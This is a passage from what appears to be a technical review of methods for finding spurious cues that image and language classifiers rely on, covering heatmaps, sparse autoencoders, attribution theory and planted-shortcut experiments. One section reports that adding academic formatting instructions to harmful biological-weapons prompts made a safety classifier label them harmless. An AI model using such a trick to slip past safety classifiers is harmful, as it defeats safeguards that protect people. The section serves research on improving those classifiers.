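To test whether ordinary networks use the same cues, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class that activated each neuron most and added noise where the neuron responded:

Noisy image = *x* + *σ*(*z* ⊙ *m*)

Here *z* is random noise, *σ* sets its strength, *m* is the heatmap and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The researchers avoided black patches because a network might fail on them just because they are unfamiliar. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Mild noise on a spurious region such as the water lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region such as the head lowered it by at most 4.6. A large region receives more noise in total, but the pattern was similar when the researchers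 equalised the amount.

In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise in at least one spurious region did at least 20 points more damage than noise in some core region. This count is lenient because it can compare the most important spurious region with the least important core one. Averaged over classes, noise did about equal damage in both kinds of region for all four standard networks tested.

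Like SpRAy, the method can expose a cue in a class that the network nearly always classifies correctly. Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss cues with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender.

### Splitting a class's evidence into components

The top neurons for a class may all respond to much the same images. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found this for hummingbirds in Singla and Feizi's network, where the top five neurons missed the bird feeders that appear in many of the training pictures. Their method, neural PCA, looks for combinations of neurons instead of individual ones.

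It collects the contributions of all neurons to class *k* in a vector *ψ*ₖ(*x*) and applies principal component analysis to the training images of that class. This finds directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, at right angles to each other, along which the contributions vary most. The class score then splits into one part per direction:

*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σₗ *α*ₗ(*x*) + constant, where *α*ₗ(*x*) = ⟨**1**, *v*ₗ⟩ ⟨*ψ*ₖ(*x*) − *ψ̄*ₖ, *v*ₗ⟩

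Here *ψ̄*ₖ is the class average and **1** is a vector of ones, so *α*ₗ is the amount that component *l* adds to or subtracts from the score. One hummingbird component picked out the feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training images.

For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the method starts from a plain grey image and alters it to raise *α*ₗ. It keeps the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigns to the class. For each of these, a person looks at the altered image, the five training images with the highest *α*ₗ, and their heatmaps, and marks the component as spurious if they mainly show something other than the object. For example, if the altered image shows a feeder without a bird and the network is confident that it shows a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the answer. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a feature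 harmful.

One researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, at 45 seconds per class. A second researcher checked the 337 marked components and kept 322.

The researchers then searched nine million photographs for ones containing the cue but not the object. Several standard classifiers labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. These photographs are better evidence than images with added noise, because nobody edited them and the classifiers wrongly predicted the class associated with the cue.

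Neuhaus and colleagues used such photographs to build Spurious ImageNet, a targeted test set with 75 images for each of 100 cues. A network's score is the chance that it assigns a class a higher probability for a real image of that class than for an image showing only the cue. A perfect score is 1, and a network that cannot tell the two kinds of image apart scores 0.5. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network, scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet, and 0.910 when first trained on a larger dataset with separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus.

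The test set includes only photographs in which at least two of four chosen classifiers, one of them the robust ResNet-50, wrongly detected the object. The scores therefore compare networks on difficult cases and don't measure how often such errors happen in use.

### Ranking images by the strength of the cue

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended Singla and Feizi's labelling to all 1,000 classes and used the spurious neurons to sort images. If *S*(*c*) is the set of spurious neurons for class *c*, then:

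Spuriosity of *x* = (1/|*S*(*c*)|) Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ(*x*) − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

The sum runs over the neurons in *S*(*c*), *r*ᵢ(*x*) is a neuron's activation, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Images of otters in water rank above images of otters on land. Moayeri and colleagues define the spurious gap as accuracy on the ten highest-ranked images of each class minus accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. It measures how much a network's accuracy drops without the cue.

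All 89 networks tested did worse without the cues, by 10 to 30 points on average. The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between networks, and networks tended to have large gaps on the same classes (average correlation 0.69). This suggests that the training data matter more than the network's design. It also supports the assumption behind all three of these methods that one robust network can be used to find cues for many others.

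The gap is an imperfect measure of reliance. In 15.7% of the classes, networks did worse when the cue was strong. They were 54.2 points less accurate on the "car wheel" images with the strongest cue, because the cue was the body of a car and networks often labeled the car instead of the wheel. A gap near zero may therefore result from two opposite effects canceling out. The images being compared also differ in ways other than the cue, as they do in SpurLens.

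A version of the method that needs less computation keeps a robust ImageNet network fixed and trains only a new last layer for another task. Applied to the celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, it found neurons that responded to faces instead of hair. The top images for brown hair mostly showed people with brown skin. Researchers had studied this dataset for its link between hair colour and gender, not race. The images and heatmaps suggest that a classifier may rely on race, but they don't measure how much.

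The amount of human judgement, and what people had to judge, differed between the three studies:

| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues | Moayeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes examined | 232 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Judged per class | 5 neurons | 10 components | 5 neurons |
| Question | Is it part of the object? | Does the cue alone suggest the class? | Is it part of the object? |
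| Marked spurious | 160 | 322 | 630 |
| Classes affected | 93 | 233 | 357 |

The counts depend on the question asked as well as the network. Fingers are not part of a sticking plaster, so they count as spurious under the looser question even if no network would classify a bare hand as a plaster.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder describes the neurons' activity using a larger set of more specific units, also called features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Within a year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

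The autoencoder rewrites the vector *x* of activations at one point in the network as:

*x* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ + *b* + *ε*(*x*)

Each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly it is present in this input. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and *ε*(*x*) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If *x̂* is the reconstruction without *ε*, training minimises:

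‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ(*x*)|

The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most of the *f*ᵢ at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *K* largest values.

Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. These autoencoder features are patterns of activity inside the network, while a spurious feature is a property of the input. The search for spurious features works if some of the patterns correspond to such properties.

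*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of labelling the features, which come without names. The researcher gives a language model texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and the model generates a candidate label for what distinguishes them. To check the label, the researcher uses a language model to mark other texts for that concept, then compares the marks with the feature's actual values.

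To find which features matter for a given behaviour, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ask what would happen if a feature were absent. If *m* measures the behaviour, such as the classifier's error on the correct label, then:

Effect of feature *i* = *m*(*x* with *f*ᵢ set to 0) − *m*(*x*)

Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimate all the effects with a method based on integrated gradients. The features with large effects, and the connections between them, form a sparse feature circuit. The circuit also includes the *ε* terms, so it shows how much of the behaviour the named features don't explain.

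### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

SHIFT, the procedure that Marks and colleagues built on these circuits, has four steps:

1. Compute the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

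The method was tested on short professional biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could predict profession from gender alone.

The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its circuit had 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at general web text that activated each one and at the words it made more likely, and judged 55 irrelevant, many of them connected with gendered language. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

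| | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time. The original classifier mostly sorted people by gender, and SHIFT nearly eliminated this without any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Removing neurons worked much less well even when the balanced data was used to choose which ones to remove.

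The procedure doesn't require anyone to suspect gender in advance, but this experiment is weak evidence that it works without that suspicion, because the people who judged the features had designed the task around gender. Gendered language is also easy to recognise as irrelevant to a profession.

### An unexpected cue in a harm classifier

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on autoencoder features to flag prompts that sought help with biological weapons. Among the features with the largest weights, they found an unplanned cue, a feature that responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as text length or heading style, and counted strongly towards "harmless".

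The cue came from the training data, which a language model had written. The feature was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three of the artificial datasets, and most of these examples were harmless. Removing the feature and retraining the classifier lowered accuracy on several test sets, so the repaired classifier would have looked worse under the usual evaluation.

Bricken and colleagues then added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier labelled nearly all of the modified prompts harmless. A second classifier, which used the model's raw activations instead of autoencoder features, did too, which shows that the shortcut wasn't a product of the autoencoder. Phrases chosen by looking at the second classifier's largest weights had far less effect on either classifier.

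They describe the work as preliminary, but it is one of the better examples of an autoencoder revealing an unsuspected cue, because a targeted test confirmed that both classifiers relied on the cue.

### Concept circuits in vision transformers

These searches end with a person deciding which features are spurious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) tries to automate that decision for vision transformers using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder turns the activations at each layer into a few active concepts and uses these to predict the outputs of certain blocks at that layer and later ones.

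Once trained, the transcoder has fixed weights, so the strength of the link between two concepts can be read from them without running any images. For an earlier concept *s* and a later concept *t*:

*w*(*s* → *t*) = ⟨Σₗ *d*ₛ,ₗ, *e*ₜ⟩

Here *d*ₛ,ₗ is what *s* adds at each layer *l* between *s* and *t*, and *e*ₜ is the pattern *t* responds to. Some large weights connect concepts that are almost never active together, so the method multiplies each weight by how often both concepts are active at once.

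To find shortcuts, the method takes the concept with the most influence on a class and looks for earlier concepts that are strongly linked to that concept but rarely occur with it in images of the class. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found.

Chen, Li and Peng checked the links on 50 classes by replacing the ten most strongly linked concepts with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, and the ImageNet transformer's from 70% to 44%. Replacing random concepts had little effect. The links therefore affect the models' predictions, although this check covered strong links in general and not specifically the ones flagged as spurious.

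The rule for flagging spurious concepts has a serious weakness. It treats a concept as legitimate if the concept is strongly linked to the class and often occurs with it. A hospital tag on 95% of diseased X-rays would meet both conditions. Chen, Li and Peng combine images from three datasets to reduce this problem, but combining them helps only if the cue is less common in some of the datasets. The rule could also flag a rare but relevant property, such as an unusual view of the object. A person still has to look at example images to learn what each concept is.

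In a second experiment, they removed concepts that differed between the circuits for land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The background was already a known cue, so the result shows that the method can isolate a known cue but doesn't show whether it can discover a new one.

### Discovering unknown cues and acting on known ones

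Sparse autoencoders have done badly in several large evaluations, two of which Peng and colleagues review. Kantamneni and colleagues found that across 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than those built on the model's own activations. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods were better than autoencoders both at detecting a given concept and at making a model write about it. After the first of these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

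Peng and colleagues reply that these tasks all begin with a known concept. Someone who already suspects the hospital tag can collect X-rays with and without it and train a detector directly. Using the autoencoder for this only loses information, because it reconstructs the activations imperfectly. The autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because it can produce a list of candidates.

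Their best evidence is work by Movva and colleagues, who searched for properties of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. They trained an autoencoder on the headlines' embeddings, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. An unreliable feature does less damage here than in a detector, because once it has suggested a concept, researchers can mark which headlines contain it and test whether it predicts engagement without using the autoencoder.

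This is a good reason to use autoencoders to suggest which spurious features a model might rely on, though Movva and colleagues looked for patterns in data, not for cues that a model uses. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge newer results in which autoencoders do better on known concepts, so the division may not last.

### Missing features and chance associations

An autoencoder can learn only the features that its training data and size allow. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues got better harm classifiers on most of their test sets when they added biology text to the autoencoder's training data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trains specialised autoencoders for rare concepts, and compares the circuits that a general autoencoder and a fine-tuned one reveal in a classifier of professional biographies. If an autoencoder hasn't learned a cue, the cue's influence ends up in the unnamed *ε* terms.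 In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, these terms accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activations.

The list also depends partly on the autoencoder's random starting point. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained autoencoders on two speech models from different random starting points. They found that just over half of the features recurred, which they regard as strong stability, but a second run may still list a cue that the first did not.

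A long list creates the opposite problem too. If 32,000 features have nothing to do with a label and a researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, about 1,600 will appear to predict it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. It creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier then receives both, and the method compares their weights:

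*W*ⱼ = |weight of feature *j*| − |weight of its copy|

A feature passes if *W*ⱼ exceeds a threshold, which is set so that on average at most 10% of the features that pass are false discoveries. In a test for features that predict whether a film review is positive, 129 of the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M passed.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal is too strong, because a feature can fail when its effect is small or when another feature carries the same information. The guarantee also assumes that the features roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful for values that are mostly zero. The result covers one small model and one task, but the risk of false discoveries applies to any search through thousands of features.

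### Features that are present but not used

Even a feature that reliably predicts the label may have no influence on the model's output. A language model learns to represent gender because this helps it predict text, but a classifier built on that model may not use gender. Knockoffs don't show whether a feature influences the output, because they test its link to the correct label.

Ablation tests whether the network uses a feature. The researcher sets the feature to zero or to its average value, leaves everything else alone, and runs the rest of the network. If the output changes, the network was using that pattern of activity. SHIFT's results are therefore direct evidence that the classifier had relied on the features Marks and colleagues removed.

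An ablation needs a control, just as an image edit does. When Chen, Li and Peng removed randomly chosen active concepts in the Waterbirds experiment, accuracy on waterbirds over land fell from 48% to 22%.

If removing a feature changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because other features may carry the same cue. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 19% to 27% of all features to erase a concept such as a speaker's accent from their speech models.

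Ablation also can't confirm that the feature's label is correct. It shows that the output depends on the feature, but a feature labelled "academic formatting" might really respond to long or polite requests. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues also tested the label by changing the prompt's formatting and observing the classifier's answer.

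## What each route can establish in principle

A targeted test can prove that a model relies on a cue without any theory about the model's internals. It is enough to find two inputs that differ only in that cue and get different answers from the model. A test that finds no failures proves much less, and how much it proves depends on the number and kind of inputs.

### What a clean test result shows

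Suppose a model fails on a group of inputs that makes up a share *p* of the data. A random input misses this group with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So:

Chance of including the group at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a group makes up 0.1% of the data, a random test set of 1,000 inputs has a 63% chance of including at least one member. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 inputs. If the group never occurs in the source of the test data, no number of inputs is enough.

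Even if the test set includes the group, the tester may not notice the problem. A model that is 95% accurate makes about 50 errors on 1,000 inputs, and a single error from the failing group would look like any other. Measuring accuracy on the group to within about ten points takes around 100 of its members, or about 100,000 random inputs if the group makes up one in 1,000. A tester who suspects that the model relies on the cue can collect or make those 100 examples directly.

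The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is below 0.05. For small *p*, this gives:

Upper limit on the failure rate ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Testing 1,000 inputs without a failure suggests a failure rate below about 0.3%. At that rate, a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year could still have 300 failures. This limit applies only to inputs like those sampled. If all 1,000 X-rays came from a hospital that doesn't use tags, the result gives no information about tagged X-rays.

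Combinations of cues also make testing difficult. Twenty yes-or-no cues form 190 pairs and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings. Each input has some setting of all 20 cues, so testers do not need a separate test for every pair. If each cue is independently present half the time, a given setting of two cues occurs in a quarter of the inputs. But a failure that requires a particular setting of ten cues occurs in only one input in 1,024, and one that requires a particular setting of all 20 occurs in about one in a million. A photograph or a page of text has far more than 20 properties, so nobody can test every combination.

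### Equal scores from different models

A good score on an ordinary test set also doesn't show which of many possible models training produced. This problem is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much these models can differ.

One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious, so early case counts can determine only this difference. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second. More early data of the same kind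 can't show which pair is right.

The same thing happens in deep networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Their ordinary accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's ordinary accuracy did little to predict its accuracy on such distorted images.

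An experiment with BERT tested reliance on a cue directly, whereas pixelation tests robustness to poor images. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, the versions' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then tested, for a range of occupations, whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between these comparisons and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so versions that were nearly equal on the ordinary test differed greatly in how strongly they associated occupations with gender.

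Some shortcuts arise differently. D'Amour and colleagues also discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had considered suspicious. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the ink can carry extra information. The most accurate model on such data would have to use the ink, and retraining with a new seed is unlikely to remove this reliance. When the cue adds no information, reliance may vary between training runs, so retraining may produce a model that relies less on the cue without losing ordinary accuracy.

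### The argument for looking inside

The theoretical case for interpretability starts from the fact that tests cover only some inputs:

1. A network's design and weights determine its output on every possible input.
2. A complete and correct account of how they do so would therefore cover inputs that nobody has tested.
3. Such an account would reveal reliance on a cue even if nobody had suspected it.

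The weights of a very simple model show how much it relies on a spurious feature. If a disease score is 0.8*t* + 0.2*s*, where *t* is the brightness of the tag and *s* is the strength of the lung shadow, a change in *t* moves the score four times as much as an equal change in *s* on every X-ray.

For a deep network, the complete account is the full list of weights and operations. Anyone with the model has this list, but nobody can understand the network by reading it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the goal of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside networks, as finding "faithful simplifications" of details that are known but opaque. The full list must contain any reliance on the tag, but a simplification may not preserve it. White-box access is also limited in how much it can add to what the outputs reveal, and Pando,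 a study of language models with hidden decision rules, gives one bound.

### What attribution scores cannot settle

A feature attribution drastically simplifies a model's behavior by assigning each feature one number. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, these numbers can be no better than guessing for inferring how a model behaves near a given input.

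The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others.

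The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide whether changing the feature within that range affects the output. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects an effect when there is one, and specificity is the chance that it reports no effect when there is none. The theorem states that, in the worst case over possible models:

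Sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves a total of 1 without looking at the model.

The proof constructs models that have the same score but differ in exactly the way the user wants to know about. Four models with a single feature, the tag's brightness *t*, illustrate the idea. The baseline is *t* = 0, and the output follows a straight line between the values shown:

| Model | Output at *t* = 0 | Output at *t* = 0.5 | Output at *t* = 1 | Score at *t* = 1 | Effect of dimming the tag slightly |
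|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Output rises |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Output falls |

With only one feature, completeness means the score must equal the output at *t* = 1 minus the output at *t* = 0. A score of 0 therefore can't distinguish A from B, and a score of 0.8 can't distinguish C from D.

In this example the score correctly gives the effect of removing the tag, which is often what a developer wants to know. It may not when features interact. For example, a model might output *t*(2*s* − 1), so that the tag *t* raises the output if the lung shadow *s* is strong and lowers it if the shadow is weak. For a patient with *t* = *s* = 1 and a baseline of zero for both, the tag's integrated-gradients score is ∫₀¹ (2*u* − 1) d*u* = 0. SHAP also gives the tag a score of 0, even though removing it would cut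 the output from 1 to 0.

These are worst cases, and real networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. When they used the scores to identify features where small changes had an unusually large effect, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, however, so the experiment did not test whether a heatmap would highlight a larger region such as a hospital tag.

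The paper also has positive results. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient always gives the right answer. For larger ones, the user can simply change the feature many times and look at the outputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate *L*, this method never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting an effect of size *ε* within a distance *δ* after *n* queries is:

Sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

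This is the sampling formula again, with 2*ε*/(*Lδ*) in place of *p*. Because the output can change only so fast, an effect can't be confined to an arbitrarily small part of the range, and random queries will eventually find it.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time. Scoring related features as a group may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, but gives a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups.

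The theorem limits what a user can conclude from the scores alone, so heatmaps may still be a good way to find suspect features. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw heatmaps highlight a copyright tag on horse pictures, then added and removed the tag to check whether the model relied on it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query.

### One neuron with two explanations

Methods that label a network's internal features face a different problem, underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender, and the example leaves open whether the model used the masculine "el" because the sentence is about a doctor.

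Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that is active in sentences about them and causes the model to write "el". The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, which may be an improper bias. Or it might detect that the person is male, in which case the model is just expressing the person's gender. Both explanations fit every training sentence.

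Ablation cannot distinguish the two explanations, because setting the neuron to zero would remove "el" under either one. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is a more demanding test. It replaces a network's activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and checks whether performance stays the same. This can expose many wrong explanations, but if "doctor" and "male" pick out the same sentences in the data, both explanations allow the same replacements and get the same result. To interpret the neuron, the researcher therefore needs a targeted test input in which only one of the two is present, such as a sentence about a male nurse.

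Lee and colleagues propose three standards for an interpretation. It should be falsifiable, meaning that some intervention could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that it holds across repeated analyses and on inputs unlike the training data. It should also be predictive, meaning that it forecasts what the model will do under new conditions. In the translation example, the "doctor" explanation predicts that the neuron will be inactive for a male nurse, while the "male" explanation predicts it will be active.

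They rate four families of methods against these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Attention weights show which parts of the input a transformer combines, and probes are simple classifiers trained to read a property from the activations. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and better versions of these methods could change them. Some evidence does support the low rating for autoencoders. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat conversations, did not generalise to ordinary web text in the same model.

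### Cues that are missing from the data

In practice, most interpretability methods start from a dataset, although the argument for using them was that they could provide information about inputs nobody had tested. Researchers need images to make heatmaps, examples to label neurons and inputs to train autoencoders. If none of these inputs contains the spurious cue, the method has nothing to highlight or label. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that this is partly why such methods have found comparatively few unknown bugs.

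Even when the cue is present, the result depends on the dataset. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) notes that the same neuron can receive two different explanations if researchers describe it using different labelled datasets. Chen, Li and Peng read a transcoder's links directly from the weights, but the transcoder had still learned its concepts from images.

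Casper and colleagues add that if a user already has data containing the cue, looking at how the model handles that data may work as well as an interpretability tool. This is convincing when the cue and the label disagree in some examples, because the model's errors can then reveal the shortcut. It is less convincing when the cue always accompanies the label, because a heatmap may highlight the cue even though the model makes no errors.

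The requirement that the data contain the cue is easier to meet for shortcuts than for some other faults, because a model learns a shortcut from cues in its training data. A developer with that data can use it to search for the shortcut, but an outside auditor with only a public test set may have no examples of the cue.

Testers can edit or generate inputs that no dataset contains. Interpretability researchers can also create new inputs with feature synthesis, which builds them from scratch to trigger a chosen response in the model.

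### Whether interpretability is needed at all

If the conclusions of interpretability need checking with tests, tests alone might be enough. The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the need for interpretability more generally in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical method achieves it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. If other methods can achieve those ends, treating interpretability as the goal needlessly rules out good solutions.

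*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) lists three problems that Krishnan identifies in debates about opaque systems. A doctor who can't follow a system's reasoning may be unjustified in accepting its answer, unable to detect bias or spurious reasoning, and unable to resolve a disagreement with it. The second problem shows the strength of Krishnan's position, because bias can sometimes be detected without following the system's reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues detected the effect of religion on loan decisions from a model's outputs alone.

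*Trust in AI* (2022) extends the argument to trust. It points out that heart patients check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker but learn to trust the device over time, without needing to understand how it works.

Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper, explains that describing how someone's neurons fired does not justify the answer they gave. This is a good objection to presenting a heatmap as a reason to accept a diagnosis. It is a weaker objection to using a heatmap to look for spurious features, because whether a model relies on a hospital tag is a causal question.

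The best reply to Krishnan is that, although interpretability is only a means to an end, the alternatives are inadequate for finding a cue that nobody suspects. A bank can test whether its model relies on religion because it knows that religion might matter, but nobody writes a test for a cue they have not thought of. A good track record is no substitute for interpretability here, because a model that uses a shortcut can have one too. A pacemaker patient's trust also depends on conditions staying much the same. Grote makes a related point about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it undermines purposes such as ensuring that a model generalises.

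Lee and colleagues give an example from natural language inference. Researchers found the shortcuts in its datasets through intuition and trial and error, then built test sets to expose them. A reliable interpretability method could in theory have found the shortcuts directly in a trained model, but Lee and colleagues say current methods do not fully meet the standards this would require.

Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations on other grounds. In one experiment they cite, teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the radiologists also saw heatmaps. But Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations may not reliably detect spurious correlations, so they do not answer Krishnan on this point.

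A defender of Krishnan's position could also point out that automated searches can propose cues without examining the model's internals, and that people can study the training data for suspicious patterns. Interpretability is therefore necessary for finding unknown cues only if it finds some that these methods miss. The copyright tag on the horse pictures, which had long gone unnoticed, counts in favour of interpretability.

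## Experiments with shortcuts planted in image and text classifiers

The copyright tag on the horse pictures shows that heatmaps can reveal a cue nobody suspected, but one success does not give a success rate. With planted shortcuts, experimenters know what a method should find and can count its misses. They usually proceed in three steps:

1. They add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class and train a network on the result.
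2. They add the cue to clean images. If the network's answers change, it relies on the cue.
3. They apply an explanation method and see whether it points to the cue.

A careful experimenter also applies the method to a network trained without the planted tag. If the method highlights the tag for this network as well, that result is a false positive.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in networks that judged bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In each faulty model, one cue marked one class. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

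To confirm that a model relied on its cue, they took clean images that the model had assigned to other classes and added the cue:

Spurious score = (images that switch to the cue's class) / (clean images first assigned to other classes)

If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays makes the model predict "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a planted cue, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

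They then made heatmaps with four methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared the heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, which is 1 for identical images. Three measures cover different situations:

- **Known cue:** how closely the faulty model's heatmap of a tagged X-ray resembles an ideal heatmap that shows only the tag.
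- **Unknown cue:** how closely the faulty model's heatmap of an untagged X-ray resembles the sound model's. This imitates a developer who has no tagged X-rays to inspect. If the two heatmaps look alike, nothing in them would alert the developer.
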